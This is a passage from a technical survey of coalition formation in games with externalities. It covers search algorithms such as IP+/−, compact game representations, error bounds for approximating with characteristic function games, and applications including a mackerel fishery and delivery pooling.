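Another 2026 algorithm, from *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, divides the calculation of coalition values among the agents before any search begins. Each agent works out its share from its own number and the total number of agents, without exchanging messages. The algorithm assigns every coalition to exactly one of its members, because an outsider would have no reason to calculate the value honestly. With 25 agents, each calculates about 1.3 million values instead of the 16.8 million for all the coalitions it belongs to. The paper explicitly excludes games with externalities, where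 an agent would have to calculate a coalition's value for each way of grouping the nonmembers.

### What a known sign restores

A search can regain its guarantees if the modeller knows that all externalities from mergers have the same sign. Michalak, Dowell and colleagues (2008) began work on this approach in *Optimal Coalition Structure Generation In Partition Function Games*. No search is needed if merging never reduces the combined value of the coalitions that merge and never harms outsiders. Every merger then raises the total or leaves it unchanged, so the grand coalition is best. Search is also unnecessary if merging never raises that combined value and never benefits outsiders, because it is then best for everyone to be alone.

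When the two effects work in opposite directions, neither extreme has to be best. The 2008 paper illustrates this with an example in which merging hurts the members but helps outsiders. Three agents earn 3 each when separate, but if two merge, the pair earns 2 in total and the outsider earns 7. Both structures total 9, so they tie. Raising the outsider's value to 8 would bring the total with the pair to 10, making it better than full separation.

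For these harder cases, the 2008 paper proved that two structures give a coalition's highest and lowest values. Rahwan and colleagues later showed that this requires only a known sign. Starting with all nonmembers separate, mergers can produce any other grouping and finally a single coalition of all the nonmembers. If every merger moves the coalition's value in the same direction, then

$$v^\delta(S) \le w(S; P) \le v^\gamma(S) \quad \text{when externalities are negative,}$$

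$$v^\gamma(S) \le w(S; P) \le v^\delta(S) \quad \text{when they are positive.}$$

The same argument gives bounds on the combined value of several coalitions.

These bounds repair the proof of the worst-case guarantee. The value of $S$ in the best structure cannot exceed its highest value in any structure, so the search only has to check a structure in which $S$ has that highest value, which determines where the search must begin.

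| Externalities from mergers | Structures to check first | Number | Result is within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The grand coalition and every division into two | $2^{n-1}$ | $n$ |
| Negative | Every structure with at most one coalition of two or more agents | $2^n - n$ | $n/2$, rounded up |
| Unknown | All of them | $B(n)$ | 1 |

Rahwan and colleagues give the second number as $2^n - n + 1$, which is one too many, since four agents have 12 such structures, not 13. In a CFG, a search can use any set of structures that contains every coalition, but with externalities it must use the structures in the table, because they may be the only ones where each coalition has its highest value.

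Further search lowers the factor. With ten agents and positive externalities, searching the first 512 structures guarantees a factor of 10. Checking the 45 structures in which two agents are alone and the other eight are together reduces it to 5. Each pair of single agents has its highest combined value in one of these structures, so single agents can be counted two at a time. Checking another 840 structures, where six agents are together and the other four are either all alone or in two pairs, reduces the factor to 4. By then the search has covered about 1.2% of the 115,975 structures.

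### The IP+/− algorithm

The 2008 paper presented a search algorithm for games with externalities, but it required that merging coalitions either never reduces or never raises their combined value. Rahwan and colleagues dropped that condition in IP+/−, which finds the best coalition structure whenever all externalities have the same sign. A user can stop the algorithm early and take the best structure it has found so far.

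The algorithm groups structures by the sizes of their coalitions. Twenty agents can be divided into only 627 combinations of sizes, so it can plan the search at this level in under a second. For each size, it finds the highest value that any coalition of that size could have. Adding these values for every coalition size in a combination gives an upper bound on the total of any structure in that group. The algorithm discards a combination if its upper bound is no higher than a total that another combination is sure to reach.

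The algorithm searches the remaining combinations in an order chosen to improve the guarantee with as little searching as possible. It finds this order by solving a small optimisation problem that weighs each possible reduction in the factor against the number of structures it would have to check.

Within a combination of coalition sizes, the algorithm builds structures one coalition at a time. It drops a partial structure if the highest possible combined value of the coalitions chosen so far, plus the highest possible values for the remaining sizes, is below the best total already found.

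In the four-agent resource game, for example, the grand coalition earns 36. A single agent earns at most 16, which happens when the other three are together, so the first upper bound for four separate agents is $4 \times 16 = 64$. Their actual total is only 23.04, but the algorithm can't rule out the structure while the bound is above 36. Once it has chosen three single agents, the fourth has nobody to merge with, so the three earn only 17.28 between them. Adding 16 for the last agent gives 33.28, which is below 36, so the algorithm can stop there.

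IP+/− can also discard one way of grouping a few agents in favour of another, but only if the lowest value of the grouping it keeps is at least as high as the highest value of the one it discards, and the grouping it keeps is no worse for everyone else. The grouping it keeps must therefore merge some of the discarded grouping's coalitions when externalities are positive, and split some of them when externalities are negative.

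In the four-agent resource game, this rule cannot discard keeping agents 1 and 2 apart, because they can earn as little as 9 together and up to 18 apart. It cannot discard merging them either, because splitting the pair would harm the others. Merging the two always raises the total in this game, but the bounds are too loose to show it.

### How well the search performs

Rahwan and colleagues tested IP+/− on random games with $n$ = 10 to 20 agents. In games with negative externalities, running time grew roughly in proportion to $2.3^n$ for two kinds of random values and $2.7^n$ for a third. With 20 agents, the algorithm explored less than 0.00001% of the search space. It found a coalition structure worth over 90% of the best total in less than 1% of its running time for the first two kinds and less than 10% for the third.

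The random games were much more regular than an arbitrary PFG. Each coalition had a base value, and its externality was a weighted sum with one weight for each nonmember. This structure reduced the storage for a 20-agent game from $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ numbers to at most about 21 million, and guaranteed that all externalities had the same sign. The results are good evidence that the search works in such games, but the values did not come from a real application.

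Rahwan and colleagues compared IP+/− with two algorithms for CFGs, one from Sandholm and colleagues and one that Dang and Jennings published in 2004, but not with the 2008 algorithm. None of the games had externalities. The comparison measured how many structures each algorithm must check, with 24 agents, to guarantee a result within a factor of 3 of the best.

| Version of IP+/− | Compared with Sandholm and colleagues | Compared with Dang and Jennings |
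|---|---|---|
| For positive externalities | 0.001% as many | 1% as many |
| For negative externalities | 0.0007% as many | 0.5% as many |

The large savings come from a better order of search. Sandholm and colleagues' algorithm checks all the structures with a given number of coalitions before it moves on, while IP+/− picks the coalition sizes that reduce the factor with the least search. A CFG algorithm could use the same order, so the comparison doesn't show that externalities make the problem easier. It also doesn't cover running times.

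An algorithm that doesn't rely on the CFG assumption must search more structures at the start. With 24 agents, the version for negative externalities must check about 16.8 million structures before it can give its first guarantee, a factor of 12. Sandholm and colleagues' algorithm reaches the same factor after about 8.4 million.

### Searching with mixed externalities

If some mergers help a coalition and others harm it, its highest value may occur in neither of the two structures that IP+/− checks. In the four-agent version of the door example, agent 4 is worth 0 when the others are all separate, because nobody opens the door. Agent 4 is also worth 0 when the others form one coalition, because they do better by leaving the door shut. But when only agents 1 and 2 merge, they open the door and agent 4 is worth 2.

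A search therefore needs another source of bounds, such as Banerjee and Kraemer's agent types, which specify whose mergers help or harm whom.

Another approach is to count what a coalition adds to the whole system instead of what it earns. Michalak and colleagues illustrate this with the structure $\{1,2\}, \{3\}, \{4,5\}$, whose coalitions would earn 5, 9 and 2 if none affected the others. Coalition $\{1,2\}$ reduces the earnings of $\{3\}$ by 4 and raises those of $\{4,5\}$ by 3. Coalition $\{3\}$ reduces the earnings of $\{4,5\}$ by 1. Coalition $\{4,5\}$ raises the earnings of $\{1,2\}$ by 2 and those of $\{3\}$ by 1.

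| Coalition | Without any influence | What it earns | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| $\{3\}$ | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| $\{4,5\}$ | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 17 | 17 |

A coalition's earnings include the effects of others on it, while its contribution includes its effects on others. Both columns total 17 because they include the same effects.

This is useful when a coalition's total effect on outsiders is the same in every structure, even if different outsiders bear it. The coalition's contribution is then a single number, and any CFG algorithm can use these numbers to find the best structure, whatever the signs of the externalities. For example, if a new shipping alliance always lowers its rivals' total value by 3, its contribution is its own value minus 3. But contributions should not be used to judge whether a coalition would leave. In the table, agents 1 and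 2 contribute 4 but earn 7.

### Shorter descriptions

A full table is wasteful if most externalities are zero or follow a pattern. Michalak and colleagues propose storing each coalition's value when all nonmembers are separate, plus a correction for every other coalition structure that contains it. Their three-agent game from the first section needs seven values and three corrections, −5, −1.9 and −2.1. This saves no storage, but a game with 20 agents and a few hundred nonzero corrections would need only slightly more storage than a CFG.

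No format can shorten the description of every game. The values in an arbitrary PFG are independent of one another, so a format that can represent every PFG needs about as many numbers as the full table for some of them. Compact formats save space only when the game has a pattern that suits them.

One family of formats stores a game as a set of rules. In a marginal contribution net, or MC-net, a coalition's value is the sum of the values of the rules that apply to it. For example, a rule might add 5 to the value of any coalition that includes agents 1 and 2 but not agent 3. A search can work directly with these rules instead of listing coalitions. *Extension of MC-net-based Coalition Structure Generation* (Ichimura, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2011) extends this kind of search to rules with negative values and to games with externalities.

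Other formats are designed for dividing the value. *Computational Aspects of Extending the Shapley Value to Coalitional Games with Externalities* (2010) uses weighted logical rules and reports that three extensions of the Shapley value, including Myerson's and McQuillin's, can be computed in time proportional to the length of the description. A later paper from an overlapping research group, *A Graphical Representation for Games in Partition Function Form* (Skibski, Michalak and colleagues, 2015), lists efficient methods for only two extensions under the earlier formats, and Myerson's is not one of them.

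Skibski and colleagues' own format is the Partition Decision Tree. Each branching point asks which coalition a particular agent is in, and the end of each branch lists amounts to add to the coalitions on that branch. In their example, the tree first asks whether agents $a$ and $c$ are together. If they are, their coalition gets 10. If not, the tree asks about agent $b$:

- If $b$ is with $a$, their coalition gets 8 and the coalition containing $c$ gets 2.
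- If $b$ is with $c$, nobody gets anything.
- If $b$ is with neither, the coalitions containing $a$, $b$ and $c$ get 5, 1 and 2.

The tree stays the same size however many other agents there are, because it doesn't refer to them. With 20 agents, it replaces a table of $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ values. The format can represent any PFG because the results of several trees can be added together.

A program can use such trees to calculate five of the six main extensions of the Shapley value in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the description. The five include the externality-free value and those of McQuillin, Macho-Stadler and colleagues, and Myerson. Finding the best coalition structure can still be hard, because rules and trees can shorten a game's description without reducing the number of possible structures.

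Restricting which structures can form also reduces the search. Skibski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2016) study games with at most $k$ coalitions in *k-Coalitional Cooperative Games*. Their example is Cold War Europe, where each country belonged to NATO, belonged to the Warsaw Pact, or stayed neutral. With 20 agents and at most three coalitions, there are about 581 million structures instead of $5.2 \times 10^{13}$. If at most two coalitions can form, each coalition appears in only one structure, so externalities from mergers disappear and a CFG is exact. Skibski and colleagues also define a Shapley value for these games and show that it can be computed from Partition Decision Trees in polynomial time.

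If no short description is available, sampling can estimate the shares. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2018) gives a method that covers many of the extensions. In each sample, the agents leave the grand coalition in random order and form groups outside, with probabilities that depend on the extension. Each agent's estimated share is the average amount by which its departure reduces the value of the coalition it leaves. With 20 agents, each sample requires about 20 values, which a program can calculate as it needs them. Ten thousand samples would take about 200,000 values, fewer than the roughly one million in a complete CFG.

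## How large must an externality be before it changes the answer?

Because the richer models take so much memory to store and so much computation to solve, a modeller may settle for a CFG whose values are slightly wrong. Whether this is safe depends on how large the errors are and how the values will be used.

Rahwan and colleagues give a characteristic function game (CFG) and a partition function game (PFG) for the same four agents. The CFG assigns each coalition its gamma value, which is what the coalition earns in the PFG when every nonmember acts alone. Because no merger in the PFG helps an outsider, this is also the most the coalition can earn. Four of the fifteen possible coalition structures matter here.

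| Coalition structure | Total in the CFG | Total in the PFG |
|---|---|---|
| $\{1,3\}, \{2,4\}$ | 4 + 6 = 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| $\{1\}, \{2,3,4\}$ | 1 + 8 = 9 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| $\{1\}, \{2,4\}, \{3\}$ | 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 | 0 + 6 + 1 = 7 |
| $\{1,2,3,4\}$ | 7 | 7 |

In the CFG, the structure with the highest predicted value is $\{1,3\}, \{2,4\}$, at 10. It actually earns 7, while the best structure, $\{1\}, \{2,3,4\}$, earns 8. Ignoring externalities therefore overstates the result by 3, but the agents lose only 1 by using the wrong structure. That loss is what matters to someone who only has to choose a structure, whereas someone who has promised the agents 10 also has to care about the overstatement.

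The structure chosen using the CFG would still be the best one if every externality were less than half its original size. When each externality is multiplied by a fraction $t$, the two leading structures earn $10 - 3t$ and $9 - t$, which are equal at $t = 1/2$. At that point the largest gap between a PFG value and the matching CFG value is 1, compared with 2 in the original game.

The answer also depends on the choice of CFG. Delta values, which assume that all nonmembers merge, are exact for every structure with two coalitions. They give the leading structures their true totals of 7 and 8, so comparing these totals identifies the right one.

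### Error bounds

Suppose that $v(N)$ is exact and that every other value is off by at most $e$:

$$|w(S; P) - v(S)| \le e \quad \text{for every coalition } S \text{ and every structure } P \text{ that contains it}.$$

Write $V(P)$ for a structure's total in the CFG and $W(P)$ for its true total. Let $P_v$ be the structure that the CFG picks and $P^*$ the one that is really best. With $|P|$ for the number of coalitions in $P$, the CFG's total for $P$ is off by at most $|P|e$, so

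$$W(P^*) \le V(P^*) + |P^*|e \le V(P_v) + |P^*|e \le W(P_v) + (|P^*| + |P_v|)e.$$

No structure has more than $n$ coalitions, so the loss from using the CFG is at most $2ne$.

In the four-agent example $e$ is 2, which makes the bound 16, twice what the best structure earns. Counting the coalitions actually involved lowers it to 8. A modeller who knows that the CFG never understates a value can do better still, because then $W(P^*) \le V(P^*) \le V(P_v)$ and

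$$W(P^*) - W(P_v) \le V(P_v) - W(P_v).$$

The loss cannot exceed the overstatement, which is 3 here. This bound is easy to calculate because it requires the true values only in the structure chosen using the CFG.

Other games come close to the general bound. Suppose a CFG assigns 10 to each of three agents alone, 20.1 to each pair and 25 to the grand coalition. Its best structure is a pair and a single agent, with a total value of 30.1. Suppose also that the CFG overstates the pair's and the single agent's values by 1 each in that structure, and understates each agent's value by 1 when all three are separate. The chosen structure then earns 28.1, while three separate agents would earn 33. The loss is 4.9, compared with a bound of $2ne = 6$.

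For departures, take a division $x$ in the core of the CFG. A coalition $S$ that leaves gains

$$w(S; P) - \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le v(S) + e - \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le e.$$

The three-agent resource game reaches this limit. Under the gamma-core division (18, 9, 9), an agent that receives 9 would gain 7 by leaving if the other two stayed together. This gain equals the error in the agent's gamma value.

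So if leaving costs a coalition at least $e$, in legal fees for example, no coalition gains by leaving a core division. The strong $\varepsilon$-core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. *Coalitional Games in MISO Interference Channels* (2014) uses it to study whether a grand coalition of radio links is feasible, then turns to a partition model because links in different coalitions interfere with each other.

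Shubik's two CFGs, which use each coalition's lowest and highest values, also bound the answer. A division in the core of the high game is stable whatever the nonmembers do. If even the low game has an empty core, no division is stable. The forecast depends on how nonmembers regroup only when the high game's core is empty and the low game's is not.

Let $u(S)$ be the value of $S$ under any arrangement of its nonmembers, chosen separately for each $S$. Replacing $v$ with $u$ changes each coalition's value by at most $e$, so an agent's marginal contribution, which is the difference between two such values, changes by at most $2e$. The agent's Shapley value is an average of its marginal contributions, so it also changes by at most $2e$. Because the values of the empty coalition and the grand coalition are exact, this limit falls to $2e(n-1)/n$, or 3 in the four-agent example.

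The actual change there is much smaller. If the four agents formed the grand coalition and shared its 7, their shares would be about 0.33, 2.33, 2.50 and 1.83 under gamma values, and 0.67, 2.00, 2.33 and 2.00 under delta values. No share differs by more than 1/3 between the two, although the same externalities reversed the choice of structure.

Setting $v(S)$ midway between a coalition's lowest and highest values makes $e$ as small as possible. In the example this halves $e$ to 1, but the two leading structures then tie at 8.5 each in the CFG.

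### Tolerances in a mackerel fishery

Atlantic mackerel migrate through the waters of the European Union, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland. *Coalition formation with externalities* (Toumasatos and Steinshamn, 2017) models the fishery, counting the United Kingdom as part of the EU, and calculates what every coalition would earn in each of the 15 possible divisions of the four into coalitions. Countries that form a coalition leave more fish in the sea, which benefits those outside it, so the externalities are positive.

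The table compares two of the eight versions of the model that were solved. These two differ only in how fast the cost of catching a fish rises as the stock shrinks. Amounts are in millions of Norwegian kroner. The two thresholds come from multiplying every externality by the same factor while holding the gamma values fixed.

| | Cost rises steeply | Cost barely rises |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland alone, other three separate | 3,418 | 1,702 |
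| Iceland alone, other three merged | 4,885 | 8,836 |
| Grand coalition | 24,479 | 34,170 |
| No division prevents departures above | 0.91 of the estimates | 0.92 of the estimates |
| Grand coalition is no longer best above | 1.84 times the estimates | 1.61 times the estimates |
| Largest change in a Shapley share, gamma to delta | 108 | 1,863 |

At their estimated size, the externalities leave the grand coalition as the best structure but are just large enough to break it up. When cost rises steeply, the amounts each of the four countries would earn by leaving while the other three stayed together add up to 24,983. This is only 504 more than the grand coalition earns, but it means that no division of those earnings can satisfy all four. If the externalities were 9% smaller, some division would.

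When cost barely rises, the externality on Iceland is almost five times as large, yet the threshold for departures hardly moves. The gain from full cooperation is also more than four times as large, so there is more to offer a country that might leave. A modeller can therefore judge whether an externality of 1,500 is large only by comparing it with the gain from cooperation.

The fishery also shows that the loss can come close to its bound. In the steep-cost version, delta values are off by at most 1,509. Under these values, keeping all four countries separate looks best, with a predicted total of 24,983. The countries would actually earn 19,317, which is 5,162 less than the grand coalition would earn. The bound for this comparison is $4e$, or 6,036, because the grand coalition's value is exact. Using gamma values leads to the correct choice, the grand coalition.

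When the gains are shared, the change of 108 is about 1% of the EU's share, but the change of 1,863 is about 14%. This is partly because, when cost rises steeply, a merger of the other three helps each country by a similar amount, between 1,236 and 1,509. When cost barely rises, such a merger helps the EU by 2,962 and each of the others by about 7,000.

The limits that de Clippel and Serrano set on how far externalities may move a share show why such differences matter. With three agents, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the externality on agent $i$ when the other two merge, and let $\sigma_i^*$ be its externality-free share. Its final share must then lie between

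$$\sigma_i^* + \frac{\min(0, \varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j) + \min(0, \varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_k)}{6}$$

and the same expression with max in place of min. Only differences between externalities appear, so equal externalities leave the shares fixed, however large they are.

In Maskin's public goods game, for example, all three externalities are 9, which fixes agent 1's share at 7.5. When De Clippel and Serrano remove the externalities on agents 2 and 3, agent 1's share can be anything from 7.5 to 10.5, so the division is less certain even though there are fewer externalities. Their method also uses a linear programme to give bounds for more agents, but they do not know how tight those bounds are. The $2e$ limit is wider because it also covers a modeller who assumes different arrangements for different agents.

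### Rearranging the nonmembers

A modeller can measure externalities directly by holding one coalition's membership fixed and regrouping everybody else. The modeller first finds the coalition's value with all nonmembers separate, then merges some of them, lets every coalition choose its best plan again, and records the new value. The original coalition must also be free to change its plan, because otherwise the test exaggerates the harm to that coalition.

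The CFG itself shows how small a change would matter. Its chosen structure is certain to remain best if, for every rival structure $Q$,

$$V(P_v) - V(Q) \ge (|P_v| + |Q|)e.$$

In the four-agent example, $\{1\}, \{2,4\}, \{3\}$ is worth only 1 less than the chosen structure, and the two structures contain five coalitions in total, so the choice is certain to be right only if $e$ is at most 0.2. This limit is cautious, since the actual pattern of externalities did not reverse the choice until $e$ passed 1. For predicting whether a coalition will leave, the tolerance is the smallest margin by which any coalition's share exceeds its value. For dividing gains, it is half the change in a share that the agents would accept.

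Iceland shows why the choice of arrangements matters. In the steep-cost version, its value changes as follows:

| Other three countries | Iceland's value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 3,418 | |
| Norway and the Faroe Islands merge | 3,578 | +160 |
| The EU and the Faroe Islands merge | 3,772 | +354 |
| The EU and Norway merge | 4,201 | +783 |
| All three merge | 4,885 | +1,467 |

A modeller who tried only the merger of Norway and the Faroe Islands would find about a ninth of the full effect. The arrangements worth testing early are therefore those that unite the largest users of a shared resource, those that nonmembers are already negotiating, and those likely to form after a departure. If all externalities have the same sign, it is enough to test the cases where nonmembers are all separate and all merged, because the coalition's values in these two cases bound its value under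 every other arrangement.

Beliefs about how nonmembers will regroup can also reduce what a modeller has to test. *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2012) applies such beliefs to firms that choose quantities. It proves that if one belief dominates another, meaning that it is a consistent shift of the other, the core under one contains the core under the other. A modeller undecided between two such beliefs only has to test the one with the smaller core. The paper also proves that the core is not empty when the market has enough firms.

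### What sampling can miss

With many nonmembers, a modeller may have to draw arrangements at random. Suppose that $k$ independent draws show no change larger than the tolerance. If a fraction $q$ of the arrangements produced a larger change, the chance of missing them all would be $(1-q)^k$, which falls below 5% once $q$ is more than about $3/k$. So 300 draws with no change above the tolerance are good evidence that fewer than 1% of arrangements produce one. But with ten nonmembers, 1% is still more than 1,100 arrangements, and the draws put no limit on how large the change from each could be.

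How the nonmembers' arrangement is drawn also matters. With ten nonmembers, the procedures that Skibski and colleagues use for different extensions of the Shapley value give very different chances of drawing the two extreme arrangements.

| Procedure | All ten together | All ten separate |
|---|---|---|
| Every arrangement equally likely | 1 in 115,975 | 1 in 115,975 |
| Each agent in turn picks an existing group or a new one, all equally likely | 1 in 512 | 1 in 3,628,800 |
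| As above, but larger groups attract agents in proportion to their size | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3,628,800 |

The first procedure would probably miss both extremes even with a thousand draws. The other two find the fully merged arrangement much sooner but almost never find the fully separate one. Testing both extremes deliberately and sampling the rest is safer.

Sampling is much better at estimating averages. Skibski and colleagues tested their method on random games with a separately drawn value for every embedded coalition. With 12 agents, about 65,000 samples took 1.5 seconds and estimated every share to within 0.018, while the exact calculation took over 37 seconds. Estimating the average of a quantity with range $r$ to within $\delta$ with 99% confidence requires at most about $1.65\,(r/\delta)^2$ samples, regardless of the number of arrangements.

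An average over the outsiders' possible arrangements can be accurate and still miss one that matters for whether an agent leaves. In an example from de Clippel and Serrano, 101 agents together earn 1 if they all cooperate. Agent 1 also earns 1 alone if the other hundred are all separate, and every other value is 0. The externality-free value gives agent 1 a share of 2/101, while the weighted average that Macho-Stadler and colleagues use gives it barely more than 1/101. An externality as large as the grand coalition's value changes the share by only about 0.01, yet it could lead agent 1 to leave, because agent 1 would earn 1 alone if the others then separated. The other hundred agents can be arranged in more than $10^{115}$ ways, so random draws would almost certainly miss this one, but a modeller who starts with all the nonmembers separate would find it immediately.

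## How well does the simple model fit real multiagent problems?

Sandholm and colleagues claimed in 1999 that "many (but clearly not all)" real multiagent problems are CFGs, because nonmembers often can't change what a coalition can do or earn. If they are right, a modeller with a new problem has some grounds for trying a CFG first. But the only work they cited in support was the vehicle routing study by Sandholm and Lesser.

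### Five dispatch centres

Sandholm and Lesser studied agents that have to solve hard planning problems and pay for the computing time. A coalition that computes for longer finds cheaper routes, but eventually the savings no longer cover the cost of computing. Let $c_S(r)$ be the cost of the best routes that coalition $S$ can find in $r$ hours, and let $p$ be the price of an hour. The coalition's value is then

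$$v(S) = -\min_{r \ge 0}\,[\,c_S(r) + pr\,],$$

which is negative because the coalition is minimising a cost.

The price of computing can decide which coalitions should form. Suppose two dispatch centres each need one hour of computing to find routes costing 10, while planning for both together takes four hours and produces routes costing 17 in total. If an hour costs 1, pooling costs 21 and working separately costs 22, so the centres should pool. If an hour costs 2, pooling costs 25 and working separately costs 24, so they should work separately.

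Sandholm and Lesser showed that the best coalition structure and its stability depend heavily on this price and on how quickly the agents' algorithms improve their routes. They then ran experiments on real data from five dispatch centres, whose routing problems were too large for the computers of the time to solve exactly. With all five centres included, the best structure paired centres 2 and 5 and left the other three separate, whether or not routes had a maximum length. Perfect planners would never lose by pooling, since they could keep their old routes, so the difficulty of planning must explain why pooling all five centres was not best.

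The study is therefore good evidence that real games can fail to be superadditive, but no evidence about externalities. Five centres can form 31 coalitions, which give 151 embedded coalitions. Solving a routing problem for each of the 151 would still produce only 31 values, because the formula does not depend on how the other centres are grouped. To learn whether real dispatch centres affect each other, someone would have to compare a coalition's actual costs under different groupings of the other centres.

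Sandholm and colleagues themselves list the 1997 study among eight works that follow the "common practice" of studying CFGs. Citing it as evidence that real problems happen to be CFGs is close to circular, because the study started from that assumption.

The assumption was still natural for this kind of problem. Sandholm (1993) describes an earlier system, TRACONET, in which dispatch centres of different companies traded deliveries. Each centre had its own vehicles and was responsible for the deliveries from certain factories. Every delivery had to be made, and each centre tried to minimise its transport costs. No centre could lose an order to a rival without agreeing to hand it over, so the problem excluded the main way one company could harm another.

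### How later papers repeat the claim

Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings (2011) repeat the claim almost word for word in *Minimum Search To Establish Worst-Case Guarantees in Coalition Structure Generation*. They support it with the 1999 paper and the 1997 study, so the second citation adds no evidence to the first. All three researchers had already worked on games with externalities, which suggests they regarded the sentence as background rather than a finding.

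In transport research, *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) similarly argues that in many real situations a coalition's value is a function of its members' assets or capabilities, which for delivery companies means the orders they hold. Mahr, Srour and colleagues, in *Agent Performance in Vehicle Routing when the Only Thing Certain is Uncertainty*, describe the routes of different trucks as "more or less independent" and give this as a sign that separate software agents could plan them. Their point is about trucks within one planning problem, and two trucks can have independent routes even if their owners compete for the same customers.

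Neither the 1999 paper nor the 2011 one counts how many problems are CFGs, so "many" is a judgement. A count would need rules, which neither paper supplies, for deciding which problems to include, whose payoffs matter, and how small an externality must be to ignore. The same delivery problem could be classed as a CFG or not, depending on whether the analyst looked at one day's routes or a year's profits.

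### Delivery pooling

Coalitions of delivery companies can affect outsiders through the roads, through customers and through the negotiations themselves.

Mak and colleagues mention that pooling deliveries can reduce road congestion as well as costs. This benefits every other driver, including those of companies outside the coalition, so the externality is positive. It is probably tiny for a few companies in a large city. If their lorries make up 1% of the traffic and pooling cuts their mileage by a quarter, traffic falls by 0.25%. Traffic planners often assume that delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, which would mean about 1% less delay. On a port road where the same companies run half the vehicles, the same cut in mileage would reduce traffic by 12.5% and delay by 41%. A CFG might therefore be accurate in the city and badly wrong at the port, though these figures are illustrations,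 not measurements.

That calculation assumes that pooling removes vehicles from the road. A group can also coordinate its routes without making fewer trips, and then outsiders may gain or lose. Connected vehicles make this easier. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) studies the possibility that these vehicles will form "exclusive clubs".

Competition for customers could have a much larger effect. In the three-firm example from Mak and colleagues, each delivery earns 1 and full cooperation gains the firms 0.88 in total. If firms 1 and 2 used their savings to cut prices and won one of firm 3's three customers, firm 3 would lose 1 in revenue and save only the cost of the detour. Its net loss could be as large as the three firms' total gain from cooperating.

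Whether this happens depends on the period the model covers. TRACONET's dispatch centres had overlapping areas, where companies would normally compete, but their orders had already been assigned. A CFG may be exact for planning tomorrow's routes, because the orders are fixed. It is less likely to be exact for deciding whether to sign a five-year agreement, because customers have time to switch companies.

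In TRACONET, centres could also affect one another through the negotiation itself. A centre that wanted to hand over a delivery announced it to other centres, which calculated their costs and sent bids. Some centres received announcements faster than they could process them, and each new bid took longer to calculate because a centre had to check that it could still make all its deliveries if its earlier bids succeeded. Two centres that negotiated more actively could therefore slow down a third. Sandholm solved the problem by having centres ignore announcements older than a certain limit.

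Unsettled bids created another connection. Let $f(X)$ be the lowest cost at which a centre can make a set $X$ of deliveries, $T_0$ the deliveries it already has, and $Z$ those it may still win through earlier bids. Taking on a further set $T$ costs it

$$f(T \cup T_0 \cup Z) - f(T_0 \cup Z).$$

Suppose a centre has room for one more delivery on a lorry going the right way. The delivery costs 3 if the space is still free, but 10 if another customer takes the space and the centre has to send a second lorry. Centre 1's possible gain from trading with centre 2 then depends on whether centre 3 accepts an earlier bid. A CFG avoids this dependence by assuming that each centre trades only within its own coalition, but TRACONET had no such rule.

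### Queues and pipelines

*Study of a Dynamic Cooperative Trading Queue Routing Control Scheme* (2018) models cooperation among vehicles in parallel queues as a partition function game (PFG). It describes the externalities of mergers as generally positive, but says they may be negative for a coalition whose members are between those of the merging coalitions.

An invented example shows how a coalition can either harm or help an outsider. Three agents are waiting in order for a single machine, and agent 2's job takes 1 minute. Waiting costs agent 3 five times as much per minute as it costs agent 1, so agents 1 and 3 form a coalition and swap places. If agent 1's job takes 1 minute and agent 3's takes 3, agent 2's wait rises from 1 minute to 3. If those two job lengths are reversed, agent 2's wait falls from 3 minutes to 1. Agents 1 and 3 gain from the swap in both cases. An operator could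 find the externality by recording waiting times, which is much easier than estimating how a company merger affects its rivals.

In gas networks, it is also easy to see how a coalition affects outsiders. *Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019) studies networks where regulation gives third parties access to pipelines. When a coalition sends gas through an outsider's pipeline, the outsider earns a profit on the transfer without joining. For example, if countries 1 and 3 agree to ship 10 units through country 2, which earns a profit of 0.5 per unit, the agreement raises country 2's value by 5.

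The paper calculates these effects one coalition at a time. It begins with the coalition that has the greatest total demand, works out the gas flows and the coalition's value, and adds the resulting profits to the values of the coalitions outside. The externality on a coalition is the sum of the externalities on its members, so the calculation doesn't need a separate estimate for every possible group. The values come from a model, but a real network would have meter readings and invoices to check them against.

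### Sensors, limited stock and shared standards

Sensor networks are another standard application of coalition formation, and Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings list them alongside vehicle routing. A CFG suits sensors that watch separate areas and send their data over separate channels, but it may not suit sensors that share a channel.

Suppose three sensors each have 4 messages to send per minute, each message is worth 1 to its sender, and their shared channel carries 10 messages per minute. If they divide the channel equally, each sends 3⅓. If sensors 1 and 2 form a coalition, they can combine their readings into 5 messages, which leaves room for all 4 of sensor 3's. The coalition raises sensor 3's value by ⅔. If sensors 1 and 2 instead sent each other more data to coordinate, their coalition could lower sensor 3's value, a negative externality.

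As an example of group buying, Michalak and colleagues describe an online retailer that groups customers so that they qualify for shipping discounts. If stock is short, filling one group's order leaves another group dissatisfied. Suppose a retailer has 10 items and fills the largest orders first, and three customers want 4, 4 and 5. If they order separately, customer 3 gets all 5. If customers 1 and 2 place a joint order for 8, customer 3 gets only 2. With 13 items in stock, customer 3 would get all 5 either way, since grouping doesn't change the total that customers want.

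Unlike customers who form their own groups, a retailer that assigns customers to groups can choose the grouping with the best overall result, even if some customers would do better in another group. It still needs to know how each group affects the others, because a discount for one group may reduce its sales to another.

Michalak and colleagues also describe Aerogistics, a British company that helps small manufacturers of aircraft components form coalitions to bid for projects too large for any one of them. All the parts of an aircraft must meet the same standards, so what a coalition spends on standardisation depends on how many other coalitions win work and how they are organised. Michalak and colleagues use this case and the retailer to motivate their model, but do not quantify the effects.

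If only the number of other coalitions matters, the externality is easy to handle. Suppose each coalition pays 1 for every other coalition with which it has to agree on standards. Then

$$w(S; P) = v(S) - (|P| - 1),$$

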